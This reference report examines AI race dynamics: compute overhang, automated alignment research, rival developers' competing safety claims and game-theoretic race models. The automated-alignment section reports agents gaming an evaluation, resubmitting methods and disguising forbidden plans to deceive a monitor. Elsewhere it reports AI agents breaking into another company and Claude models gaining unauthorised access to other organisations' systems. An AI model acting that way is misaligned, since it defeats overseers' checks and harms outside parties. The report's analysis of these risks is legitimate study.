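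If AI research stopped for five years while the supply of computing power kept doubling every year, a developer could then train a system with 32 times as much computing power as before. Had research continued, developers would have taken smaller steps, and people might have learned from the intermediate systems. After a three-month pause, the available computing power would have grown by only 19%. The five-year figure is probably too high, because investors would be unlikely to keep buying AI chips at that pace if nobody could train better models with them.

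This is a serious objection to any plan that halts training for years and leaves chip production alone, but a weak one to a delay of a few months. It also doesn't rule out slowing the growth of the computing power used to build new models. Altman himself suggested that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to limit that growth.

OpenAI's spending is hard to reconcile with the overhang argument. In early 2024 Altman was reportedly seeking as much as $7 trillion to expand the production of AI chips, and OpenAI has since committed to buy about $750 billion of computing power. If a shortage of chips is holding AI back, making more chips speeds up progress. If progress instead depends on finding a better algorithm, having more chips makes the jump in capabilities larger when someone finds it. Either way, someone mainly worried about an overhang would have little reason to speed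 up chip production.

A developer can have an overhang even while every chip is in use, because chips can be moved between models. OpenAI could reply that if each new data centre is used immediately, developers learn something at every step and no reserve builds up. Futurism's *Bragging Rights* quotes a company memo that called computing power "a product constraint", and OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of it in 2025. But according to The Next Web, OpenAI moved Astra into more secure environments in August 2026, and in the following week the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop, so the total fell by only about 2%. If chips can be taken off one model that quickly, they can presumably be moved to a more promising one almost as quickly.

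The steps between models are also getting large. OpenAI trained Astra on about 100,000 graphics processors over 90 to 120 days, according to Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026), and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expects the next model to use 400,000. Huang gave no date, and he has an interest in the forecast because his company sells the processors. If he is right, the computing power used in a training run will grow at least fourfold from one model to the next.

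In November Pachocki reported in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the log-perplexity of its models, which is their average error in predicting the next piece of text, had fallen much more steeply in 2026. OpenAI attributes this mostly to long-term investment in research and computing power, so by its own account the spending has made progress less gradual. Pachocki also thinks it conceivable that AI will produce a burst of fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027. Such a burst, arriving when developers have more chips than ever, would be very close to the jump that the 2023 statement was meant to avoid.

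Steady improvement in a model's underlying score doesn't guarantee steady change in what it can do, either. This matters because society can adapt to small steps only if it can roughly predict where they lead. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematical problems for more than a year when it moved to a model that scored about 0.76 and began getting one groundbreaking result after another. Pachocki says nobody could have known in advance that such abilities would appear at those scores.

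Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compared the 2023 statement to ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. OpenAI's promise of later caution wasn't empty, since it did pause some of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, but by then its agents had already broken into another company. Delays that short can't show whether a pause causes a dangerous jump afterwards, and nobody has yet tried one that is long enough.

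### AI that does the safety research

In September OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gave a further reason for building AI that can do AI research: "An automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher." Human researchers are few and slow, while a company can run thousands of copies of a model. If the copies can do good alignment work, safety might keep pace with capability however fast that grows. In April Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) examined this possibility by testing Claude on ways of using weak models to supervise the training of stronger ones. The August study by Chen and colleagues extended this research to ten common alignment failures.

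| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's stated belief instead of keeping to the truth |
| Jailbreaks | Carries out a harmful request that an attacker has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Obeys an instruction hidden in a document or a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | Says something false under pressure while knowing better |
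| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a method, wrote it up before seeing any results, and trained a small model for about half an hour on one processor. A separate evaluator then scored the model on three to five public tests. The agents could build on one another's results. A monitoring model checked their code and rejected methods that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.

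The researchers measured how much of the gap to a perfect score a method closed:

(score after training − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

A model that went from 40% to 70% would have closed half the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this fraction across the tests. That mean is zero if any test shows no improvement, so the agents had to improve the model on every test. The evaluator disqualified methods that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

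Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a test that the agents had never seen. The chosen methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they improved behaviour in almost all of the simulated conversations that the researchers used as a further check.

The comparison with humans is less impressive than it first looks. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who averaged two and a half years in AI safety and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the humans submitted a proposal and never saw how it performed, while the agents could learn from roughly 150 scored attempts.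 The best of 150 noisy scores will also look better than it is. Anthropic's chart for deception shows 85% for Claude and 20% for the humans, but the human figure is the average of six proposals. Against the best human proposal, Claude's advantage was 20%. Chen and colleagues see the results as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine, and don't treat them as a direct comparison with humans. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with the $150 an hour paid to the humans.

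The researchers found agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, while others imitated the format of a test or disguised a forbidden plan to deceive the reviewer. None of the methods the study reported came from these attempts. However, the monitor relied partly on the agents' written reasoning, and OpenAI found that this kind of evidence was becoming less dependable in Astra.

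The experiment with the early checkpoint of Opus 4.8 comes closest to what developers hope for, because the model doing the research, Claude Sonnet 5, was weaker than the one it was correcting. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8 after its full alignment training. But Sonnet 5 scores only two points below Opus 4.8 on the Epoch index, a difference of less than two months of progress, so the result doesn't show that a much weaker model could do the same. The 65% figure also covers only these ten failures, while Anthropic's full training has to deal with many others. Outsiders can repeat the main study with the published code, but they have to rely on Anthropic's account of the checkpoint experiment.

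All ten failures have tests with scores, but much of alignment research doesn't. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2026) argues that important parts of alignment research are fuzzy and hard for people to check. It warns that even agents that aren't sabotaging the work could make systematic mistakes that neither they nor their human supervisors notice, and everyone would then be confident in a system that wasn't aligned. Chen and colleagues chose measurable failures partly to avoid this problem, so their success doesn't show that agents can overcome it. A stronger test would be to plant faults that no public benchmark covers and see whether the agents could find and correct them.

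OpenAI's agents still often need human help with longer tasks. Fortune (2026) reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI estimates that, among research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share agents could complete alone rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. OpenAI doesn't separate alignment tasks from the rest in these figures, but it says that human work on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September, partly because existing researchers moved from other areas.

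Pachocki expects AI to contribute significantly to alignment and monitoring, but thinks it unlikely that this progress will be fast enough to allow the full acceleration he considers possible in training. Chen and colleagues give a reason why it might lag. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to train. Some dangerous faults may appear only when a model has worked on its own for days, and researchers may need many such runs to measure a fault reliably. Capability researchers often get answers sooner. Altman said in 2023 that it was important for the ratio of safety progress to capability progress to increase, but Pachocki expects that it would fall at full speed.

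A developer could respond by giving alignment a larger share of its agents and computing power, since the same agents can work on alignment or capabilities. It could also slow down, and automated research makes a short delay more useful. A month allows fifteen 48-hour searches in a row, each building on the results of the last. It would allow far fewer experiments on faults that take days to appear even once.

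## Can rival developers all be right that they are the safer one?

Developers who argue that a careful developer should build advanced AI first are claiming that one developer is safer than the others, and they usually mean themselves. Musk made this claim for OpenAI and later for xAI. If the five leading American developers each claimed to be the safest, at least four of them would be wrong.

Two rival developers could each honestly and reasonably conclude that it is the safer one, even though at most one of them is, because they have different evidence. Each watches its own engineers test a model for weeks, but learns about the other's testing mostly from what the other publishes and from what goes wrong.

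Rival developers' claims to be safer can sound contradictory and still be compatible. One company might be less likely to lose control of its AI, while another is less likely to use AI to seize power. Amodei's claim that overall risk is lower than it would be without Anthropic could be true, and so could the same claim by OpenAI about itself. But if two companies each claim to be less likely than the other to lose control of an AI, at least one of them is wrong.

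### Two developers who mean well

The figures in this example were made up for this reference. Two developers, A and B, care only about avoiding a catastrophe. Each believes that its own system would carry a 10% risk of causing one and its rival's a 20% risk. In fact, each system would carry a 15% risk. If both developers race, or neither does, each has a 50% chance of being first. A developer that races alone has a 90% chance. Each developer that races adds 3 percentage points to the risk by speeding up development.

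Racing therefore raises a developer's chance of being first by 40 percentage points, whatever its rival does. Under the earlier condition for racing, A expects a benefit of 4 points (40% of the 10-point difference in risk) and a loss of 3, for a net gain of 1 point. B makes the same calculation with the names reversed.

| | Risk by A's estimate | Risk by B's estimate | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|
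| Neither races | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Only A races | 14% | 22% | 18% |
| Only B races | 22% | 14% | 18% |
| Both race | 21% | 21% | 21% |

So both race, and the risk rises from 15% to 21%. Each developer also estimates the risk at 21% if both race, so each dislikes this result even without discovering its mistake. But each thinks that holding back alone would raise the risk to 22%.

Now suppose A is right that its system would carry half the risk of B's, so the figures in A's column are the true ones. The best outcome would be for A to race alone, with a 14% risk, and B's well-meant decision to join would add 7 points. If B is going to race anyway, A's racing lowers the risk by only one point, even though A is much safer.

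### Shared aims and mistaken beliefs

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) asked when people can defeat their own aims by all following the same theory about how to act. He showed that this can't happen if the theory gives everyone one common aim, such as making the outcome as good as possible. In his terms, a person successfully follows the theory by doing whichever available act actually does the most for the aim. If a group's acts together produce the best possible outcome, nobody could have improved it by acting differently, so everyone has successfully followed the theory.

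A theory that gives people different aims has no such protection. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two suspects can take two years off his own sentence by confessing, whatever the other does. But if both confess, they get ten years each, and if both stay silent, they get only two.

A and B share an aim and still do badly, but they are not a counterexample, because neither successfully follows that aim in Parfit's sense. In the table, racing adds 3 points to the true risk whatever the other developer does, so two developers that knew the true figures would both hold back. When developers race to a result that is worse by everyone's standards, they usually either want different things or are mistaken about something.

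The one exception is poor coordination. Parfit noted that people with the same aim can each make the best response to what the other is doing and still miss a better pair of choices. Developers in that position could fix this by talking, since neither would gain from misleading the other.

Real developers probably do want different things. Each would like the revenue for itself, and Musk's early emails were largely about who would control AI. Such aims needn't be selfish. Parfit pointed out that people fall into the same trap when they put their families first, and someone who sincerely wants AI to be safe may also want his own country to control it. Better evidence about safety could end a race that comes from mistaken beliefs, if developers change their minds when they should, but it wouldn't end one that comes from conflicting aims.

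### What a rival's disagreement is worth

Two developers that each claim to be the safer one know that they disagree, and this knowledge is evidence. Robert Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) proves that if two ideal reasoners have the same priors, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Having the same priors means that they would assign the same probabilities if they had the same information. Common knowledge means that both know something, each knows that the other knows it, and so on indefinitely.

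Suppose developers A and B both start out thinking they are equally likely to be the safer one. A runs a private test and gets a result that is three times as likely if A is safer, so it raises its estimate of the probability that A is safer to 75%. B runs a separate test that favours B just as strongly, so it lowers its estimate of the same probability to 25%. When they exchange these figures, each can work out how strong the other's evidence must have been. The two results cancel out, and both developers should return to 50%. Neither has to see the other's test because a person's opinion is a powerful summary of what that person knows, as the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson explain in a passage reproduced by Econlib (2015).

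The theorem's conditions are demanding, so it doesn't show that actual developers are irrational. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls the assumption of identical priors problematic and adds that it can be hard to make everyone's honest estimates common knowledge. This is especially hard for companies, because a developer that calls itself the safest may be advertising, and its rival learns little from a claim the developer would have made whatever it believed.

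Elga (2006) also argues, in *Reflection and Disagreement*, that imperfect people should give equal weight to their own opinion and that of someone they consider equally competent when the two disagree. He imagines two friends who watch a horse race and disagree about which horse won. If one of them could reasonably be 70% confident of being right each time this happened, then after many disagreements he could conclude that he was the better judge without ever checking who had won. Elga finds that absurd. A company that counted every dispute over a release as another example of its rival's carelessness would likewise be building a case for its own superiority without checking who was right.

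In *Epistemology of Disagreement*, Christensen (2007) describes a case in which a mistake would harm a third person. Two doctors study the same patient, and one gives a 65% probability to a diagnosis that calls for an excruciating treatment, while the other gives it 35%. Christensen thinks the first doctor can't order the treatment while admitting that the evidence supports his colleague's figure just as well, and that he should either move towards her view or have grounds for thinking that she has weighed the evidence badly.

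In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly (2011) rejects the equal weight view. He thinks the same evidence can permit slightly different degrees of confidence, so two people may knowingly differ and both be reasonable. In earlier work he argued that how far each should move depends on who judged the evidence correctly. His later view also takes into account that an equally competent person disagrees. On either view, a developer that really is safer, and has read the evidence correctly, may have good reason to stay fairly confident. But this doesn't help outsiders, who can't tell which developer that is.

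The developers are also not "epistemic peers" in the strict sense. Kelly (2006) requires peers to have equal exposure to the evidence as well as equal intellectual virtues, and each developer has seen a great deal that its rivals haven't. Elga's looser definition fits them better. He counts two people as peers if, before looking into the disputed question, one would expect them to be equally likely to be wrong if they disagreed about it.

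This dispute between philosophers matters less to the decision to race than it might seem. Suppose A accepts that it may have the risks backwards, with its own system carrying the 20% risk and B's the 10%. Racing then reduces the overall expected risk only if A is more than 87.5% confident in its original view. At 70% confidence, the expected difference in risk shrinks from 10 points to 4, and the expected benefit of racing falls from 4 points to 1.6, well below the 3 points of risk that racing adds. A could give its own judgement considerable extra weight and still have to conclude that it should hold back.

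### When the most optimistic developer decides

Even developers with good intentions and unbiased judgement would take too many dangerous steps if each acted alone. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. If N developers each have an independent probability p of wrongly judging a dangerous step to be safe, the chance that at least one of them takes it is

1 − (1 − p)^N

With five developers and a 20% chance of error for each, that is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. With nine developers it is 87%.

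The problem resembles one in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the object's value. A sensible bidder allows for this by asking what the object is likely to be worth if everyone else has valued it less. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people deciding whether to take a risky step should similarly ask how good it is likely to be if everyone else has decided against it. In one of their examples, each of four people should act only if their estimate of the benefit exceeds one standard deviation of the error in such estimates. They also found that letting the tallest person decide for the whole group works nearly as well as this calculation, because then only one person's error can lead to action.

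The 67% figure holds only if the errors are independent. AI developers use similar methods and hire from one another, so they probably make some of the same mistakes. Shared mistakes make it less likely that at least one developer errs, but more likely that all of them do. In the model, a step is also equally good or bad whoever takes it, but a developer that claims to be safer than its rivals denies this. The curse therefore applies best to steps whose danger depends little on the developer, such as publishing the weights of an AI model that can carry out cyberattacks.

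Bostrom and colleagues give a historical example of a decision based on a belief about a rival. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could produce an enormous explosion, and at first he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

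Deferring to others has drawbacks too. Most people who could have leaked the Pentagon Papers presumably thought it would do more harm than good, so a rule of following the majority would seem to have stopped Daniel Ellsberg from leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues concede that mavericks may have done more good than harm over the centuries, though they suspect that people remember the successes better. An AI company that followed the majority on everything might also keep quiet about a danger that its rivals preferred not to mention.

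### Reasons to distrust a favourable comparison

The errors discussed so far are as likely to go one way as the other, but errors in judging oneself tend to be in one's own favor. Christensen mentions a finding that professors vastly overrate their own teaching. In *Disagreement and Public Controversy* (2014), he imagines a listener at a school music contest who is convinced that Kirsten played much better than Aksel. The man in the next seat thinks the opposite, but he turns out to be Aksel's father, so the listener has little reason to change her mind. A chief executive comparing his company's safety with a rival's is in much the same position as the father, and he also has a fortune at stake.

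Evidence about professors and parents applies to AI companies only by analogy, but hiring and departures probably make the bias stronger at these companies. People who trust a developer's approach to safety are more likely to join it, and those who lose that trust are more likely to leave, which makes the remaining staff more confident as a group. Business Standard reported that Coxon's departure from Anthropic in September followed that of a colleague, Jon Benton, who had warned that AI companies were "underinvesting in safety".

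Some of the leaders' statements about themselves suggest that they aren't simply engaging in self-flattery. In 2026, Amodei, Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Hassabis all indicated that AI might be advancing too fast for safety measures to keep up. But it's easier for a leader to say that the whole industry is moving too fast than to say that a rival is more careful, and none of the four called a rival more careful in Business Standard's account.

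Developers can be surer of their own sincerity than their rivals can. Amodei knows whether he means what he says about safety, but he can't be equally sure about Altman. Christensen discusses a similar argument by the philosopher Jennifer Lackey. If a friend insists that a familiar restaurant is on a different street from the one you remember, it may be reasonable to conclude that the friend is joking or confused, because you can more easily rule out that you are joking or confused yourself. The argument works best when the answer is nearly certain to begin with, and it is weaker in disagreements between large groups, because nobody has such private knowledge of everyone on their own side. Both limits apply to companies with thousands of staff arguing over a risk that nobody can measure, and even sincere people can build an unsafe system.

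### Evidence that could break the tie

None of this shows that the developers are equally safe. They differ in their staff, methods and security, and one may be much safer than the others. When its rivals make the same claim, a developer has reason to doubt its own, but that doesn't refute it. Christensen asks people to give way when they have strong reasons to think the other side is equally competent, not merely when they lack reasons to think it is worse. A developer that knows little about its rival therefore doesn't have to assume that the two are equal, but it also has no basis for putting the rival's risk at twice its own.

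The evidence has to be independent of the dispute. In one of Elga's examples, someone already knows that his friend reasons badly in hot weather. If they disagree on a hot day, he can fairly trust his friend's judgement less, because his reason for doing so doesn't depend on his own answer. Similarly, an impartial judge could decide in advance that shortened testing makes a safety claim less reliable, and apply that rule to every company. Neither a company's account of its own values nor tests that it designed and ran on its own model would count for much by this standard.

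Public records of accidents are also a poor guide to which developer is safer. In July 2026, the same month that OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic said a review of its own evaluations had found three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' live systems, Business Standard reported. Such counts depend on how hard each company looked and how much it chose to disclose. A fair comparison would need the same people to search both companies' records in the same way.

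Identical tests by outsiders would be better. Hassabis has proposed an industry-wide body that would test frontier models before release, and Musk has suggested that competitors review one another's models. Rivals would be highly motivated to find faults, so if they searched hard and found few, that would be some evidence of safety. They would also be tempted to exaggerate, so a judge should count only faults that someone else can reproduce. The tests would have to be large, because by the usual statistical standards it takes about 200 trials of each model to reliably tell a 10% failure rate from a 20% one. Researchers can run that many trials for a specific fault, such as disobeying an instruction to stop, but not for a catastrophe.

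Developers could also test their own judgement. Christensen describes two weather forecasters who can compare their records using the Brier score, which averages the squared differences between the probabilities they gave and what happened (counting 1 if an event occurred and 0 if it didn't). Before each round of outside tests, a developer could publish separate probabilities that its own model and its rival's would fail. If it kept underestimating its own failures and overestimating its rival's, a judge would know to discount its larger claims.

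People who have worked for rival developers are another source of evidence. Kim reports in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way* that Coxon had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and that he left Anthropic before his stock options vested. So he knew both companies from the inside and had given up a financial reason to flatter Anthropic. But anyone comparing the companies would want to hear from many such people, and Coxon's complaint that neither company was acting responsibly doesn't help to rank them.

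## What game theory says about racing and safety effort

Developers that race because they have misjudged one another may stop when they see better evidence. But developers can also race when they judge everything correctly. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps explain when this happens and what might prevent it.

### Two games that look alike

Suppose developers A and B must each decide whether to take care or hurry. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is the value of the result to A, and the second is its value to B. The numbers were chosen for this report.

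In a prisoner's dilemma, each developer would most like to hurry while the other takes care:

| | B takes care | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes care** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A hurries** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by hurrying whatever B does. It gets 4 rather than 3 if B takes care, and 2 rather than 1 if B hurries. The same is true for B, so both hurry and get 2, although each would get 3 if both took care.

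In an assurance game, each party prefers to cooperate if it is confident that the other will:

| | B takes care | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes care** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A hurries** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here A wants to do whatever B does. If both take care, neither has a reason to change, but the same is true if both hurry. With these numbers, A should take care if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to do so.

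Trust can therefore lead both developers to take care in an assurance game, but not in a prisoner's dilemma, where A would hurry and collect its 4 points even if it were certain that B would take care. Only a change in the payoffs can help. For example, a 2-point fine for hurrying would make care the better choice for both developers.

Public statements don't show which game the developers are in. In either game, a developer would like its rivals to slow down, so it has reason to call for a general slowdown. The games differ in what the developer would do if its rivals agreed and kept their word. Because a developer can call for a slowdown whatever it intends to do, economists look for costly signals, meaning actions that a developer with other intentions wouldn't find worthwhile.

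The game may also depend on what developers want. A company that fears a catastrophe has good reason to want everyone to take care, but one that mainly wants customers can gain from a rival's pause. Good intentions don't rule out a prisoner's dilemma. In the earlier example, two well-meaning developers each thought that racing would lower the risk whatever the other did, so by their own estimates they were in one.

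### What makes cooperation easier

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, list five factors that make AI companies more likely to cooperate on safety. All three were then affiliated with OpenAI. Their factors fit neatly into a condition for taking care. If p is the chance that the rival takes care, A should do the same when

p × (value if both take care − value of hurrying alone) > (1 − p) × (value if both hurry − value of taking care alone)

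| Factor | Effect on the condition |
|---|---|
| High trust | p is higher |
| Shared upside | Both taking care is worth more |
| Low exposure | Taking care alone costs less |
| Low advantage | Hurrying alone gains less |
| Shared downside | Both hurrying is worse |

In the prisoner's dilemma above, the left side is never positive, so no amount of trust is enough. A larger shared upside or a smaller advantage from hurrying alone can make it positive, turning the dilemma into an assurance game. Low exposure and a shared downside reduce the trust that an assurance game requires. For example, if taking care alone were worth 1.5 to A instead of 1, A would need to be only 33% confident that B will take care.

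### A race with one winner

These tables allow only two choices, but a developer can skimp on safety by a little or a lot. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that can choose any safety level from 0 to 1. Each team also has a random capability between 0 and some maximum. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

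A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds losing. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the leader's is greater than the runner-up's by a gap of Δ. The leader's choice of safety follows in three steps:

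1. If the leader wins with safety s, the runner-up's expected value is (1 − e) × s.
2. To overtake, the runner-up has to make up the gap by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its expected value is then also about s − Δ.
3. The runner-up is content to lose if (1 − e) × s is at least s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without tempting the runner-up to overtake, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, capped at 1. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2 and runs an 80% risk of disaster. If e falls to 0.5, its safety level doubles to 0.4.

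When capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average gap between the top two of n teams is 1/(n + 1). If enmity (e) is 1, the expected risk of disaster is therefore 1 − 1/(n + 1), or about 67% for two teams and 83% for five. Halving enmity lowers the risk for two teams to about 42%, partly because the gap is then large enough for complete safety in a quarter of races. With five teams, it lowers the risk only to 67%, because the top two are usually close together.

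These percentages depend heavily on the arbitrary scale used for capability, so they aren't forecasts. If capabilities range from 0 to 2, skimping on safety makes less difference to who wins, and the risk for two teams at e = 1 also falls to 42%. The direction of each effect is more informative. When every team knows the others' capabilities, more rivals, closer rivals and greater enmity all make the winner less safe.

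The model partly supports the argument for building a lead, because a leader with a bigger lead chooses more safety. But the leader does this because it can be safer without falling behind, and any other team would do the same in its place. The model therefore supports having a wide gap but doesn't favor any particular developer as the leader.

The model also shows a danger in how developers talk about their rivals. Musk feared that DeepMind's success could lead to a dictatorship, and Amodei fears the same of an authoritarian state. Both fears are about a rival whose AI works as intended, which is what enmity measures in the model. The more a team fears a rival's success, the more of its own safety it gives up in the model to prevent that success.

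### When rivals know more about one another

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know only their own capability, and teams that don't know even that. Their formulas give these risks for two teams:

| Range of capabilities and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0 to 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
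| 0 to 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when developers know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. Compared with knowing only their own, knowing their rivals' as well makes no difference to the risk in the top row, lowers it in the middle row and raises it in the bottom row.

This happens because what teams know about each other affects when they take large risks. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks if that capability is low. But a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too, which becomes rare as the range of capabilities widens. If everyone's capability is public, the leader takes large risks whenever the runner-up is close behind, however strong they both are. Close finishes also become rarer as the range widens, but more slowly.

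Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, qualify this result by adding luck. In their model of two states, the chance that state 1 wins is

exp(m × k₁) ÷ [exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂)]

where k is a state's capability minus its safety and m is the race's decisiveness. When m is 0, the winner is a coin toss. When m is 6, a state whose score is 0.1 higher wins 65% of the time, and one whose score is 0.5 higher wins 95% of the time. As m grows without limit, the highest score always wins and the model becomes that of Armstrong and colleagues.

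Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is riskier than private information only when decisiveness is high (above m = 6 in their main example). States that learn about each other may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are level and cut safety drastically. When decisiveness is low, luck plays a large part and a level rival gains little by skimping on safety, so the benefit of discovering a wide gap matters more.

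This leaves the answer for AI unclear. OpenAI's early capability lead didn't stop Anthropic from earning more by late 2026, so small leads don't seem to decide the contest for revenue. But if recursive self-improvement can turn a small lead into a permanent one, the contest for technical priority is highly decisive, and it would be much more dangerous for the leaders to know they are level.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with the Cold War. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States learned that it was close behind and sped up a satellite programme that had suffered delays. In the missile race, by contrast, secrecy led the US Air Force to believe that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to catch up. By the time it discovered its mistake in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. These cases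 fit the model, but they were chosen to illustrate it, so they are weak evidence for it.

An extension of the model, in which the loser's safety counts as well as the winner's, is closer to AI, where several developers release powerful systems and any of them could cause a disaster. Both sides choose less safety in this version because care slows a developer down as much as before but removes only part of the danger. If neither side knows its capability, enmity is 0.9 and both sides' safety counts equally, each chooses only 55% as much safety as it would if only the winner's mattered (unless the model already has them choosing complete safety).

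### Races that last many rounds

In a longer race, a developer can respond to its rival's previous move. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) compares three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and conditionally safe, which starts safe and then copies the rival's previous move. An unsafe developer moves s times as fast as a safe one, but has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its gains. In a simulated population, players tend to copy the strategies that earn the most.

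Suppose the prize for finishing is much larger than anything developers can earn along the way. Two unsafe developers finish s times as quickly as two safe ones, but each keeps its share only with probability 1 − p. They would therefore both be better off safe if s × (1 − p) is less than 1, which means that

p > 1 − 1/s

But safe play spreads only if the risk is higher still. Count the prize as 1 per unit of time for a pair of safe developers. A safe developer gets ½ against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets s × (1 − p) against a safe rival and half that against an unsafe one. If a developer is equally likely to meet either kind of rival, safe play earns more only if

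p > 1 − 1/(3s)

If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%:

| Risk of a setback | Better for the developers as a group | What spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe |

Han and colleagues conclude that regulation helps when the risk is between 33% and 78%, where private incentives conflict with the common interest. Above 78% regulation is unnecessary, and below 33% it would do harm by slowing a race whose risks are worth taking.

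That last conclusion depends on whose losses count. Han and colleagues obtain similar results when one developer's setback also hurts the others in the race, but most people whom an AI catastrophe would harm aren't in the race at all. Suppose that each setback costs outsiders nine times what it costs the developer. Safe development then becomes better for everyone taken together once the risk exceeds 3.3% instead of 33%, while developers still have no selfish reason to be safe until it reaches 78%. The range in which private and social interests conflict becomes much wider. (This extension is the reference's own.)

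Safe and conditionally safe strategies do much better when the final prize is very far away, because developers then care more about what they earn in each round. These strategies can prevail even when everyone would earn more by taking risks. Developers that believe the finish is near therefore have more reason to cut corners, and they will presumably act on that belief even if it is wrong.

### When safety research backfires

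*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary working paper, explains why better safety research might not help in all of these races. In its model, two states decide whether to deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. They can also choose between a more capable version and a safer one. Research that makes the capable version safer also makes it more tempting to deploy, an effect called risk compensation.

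Suppose a state can deploy a weak version with a 2% risk of disaster or a strong version with a 20% risk. It would accept at most a 12% risk to get the strong version's advantages, so it deploys the weak one. Then researchers halve the strong version's risk to 10%. The state switches to it, and the risk of disaster rises from 2% to 10%. The research makes the world safer only if it brings the strong version's risk below 2%.

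A more hostile state might accept a risk of 25%. It would already be using the strong version, so the same research would halve the danger. Stafford and colleagues find that, for this reason, safety insights are more likely to reduce the overall risk when enmity is high, and that an insight has to be more effective to do so when enmity is low. A developer that claims its safety research benefits everyone therefore has to consider what it and its rivals will release as a result.

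The public summary of *Safety Not Guaranteed* also suggests that a clear lead isn't always safest. If the rivals are very hostile and the laggard isn't far behind, the laggard will take a gamble and cut corners, so the risk falls if it catches up. If they are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, a wider lead never makes the leader less safe. A leader that pulls away from a capable and very hostile rival may thus become safer itself while making the rival more dangerous.

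*The IAEA Solution* models one possible remedy, a pact in which the laggard stays out of one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact can be self-enforcing, but when the rewards for being first are high, it works only for some sizes of the gap between leader and laggard.

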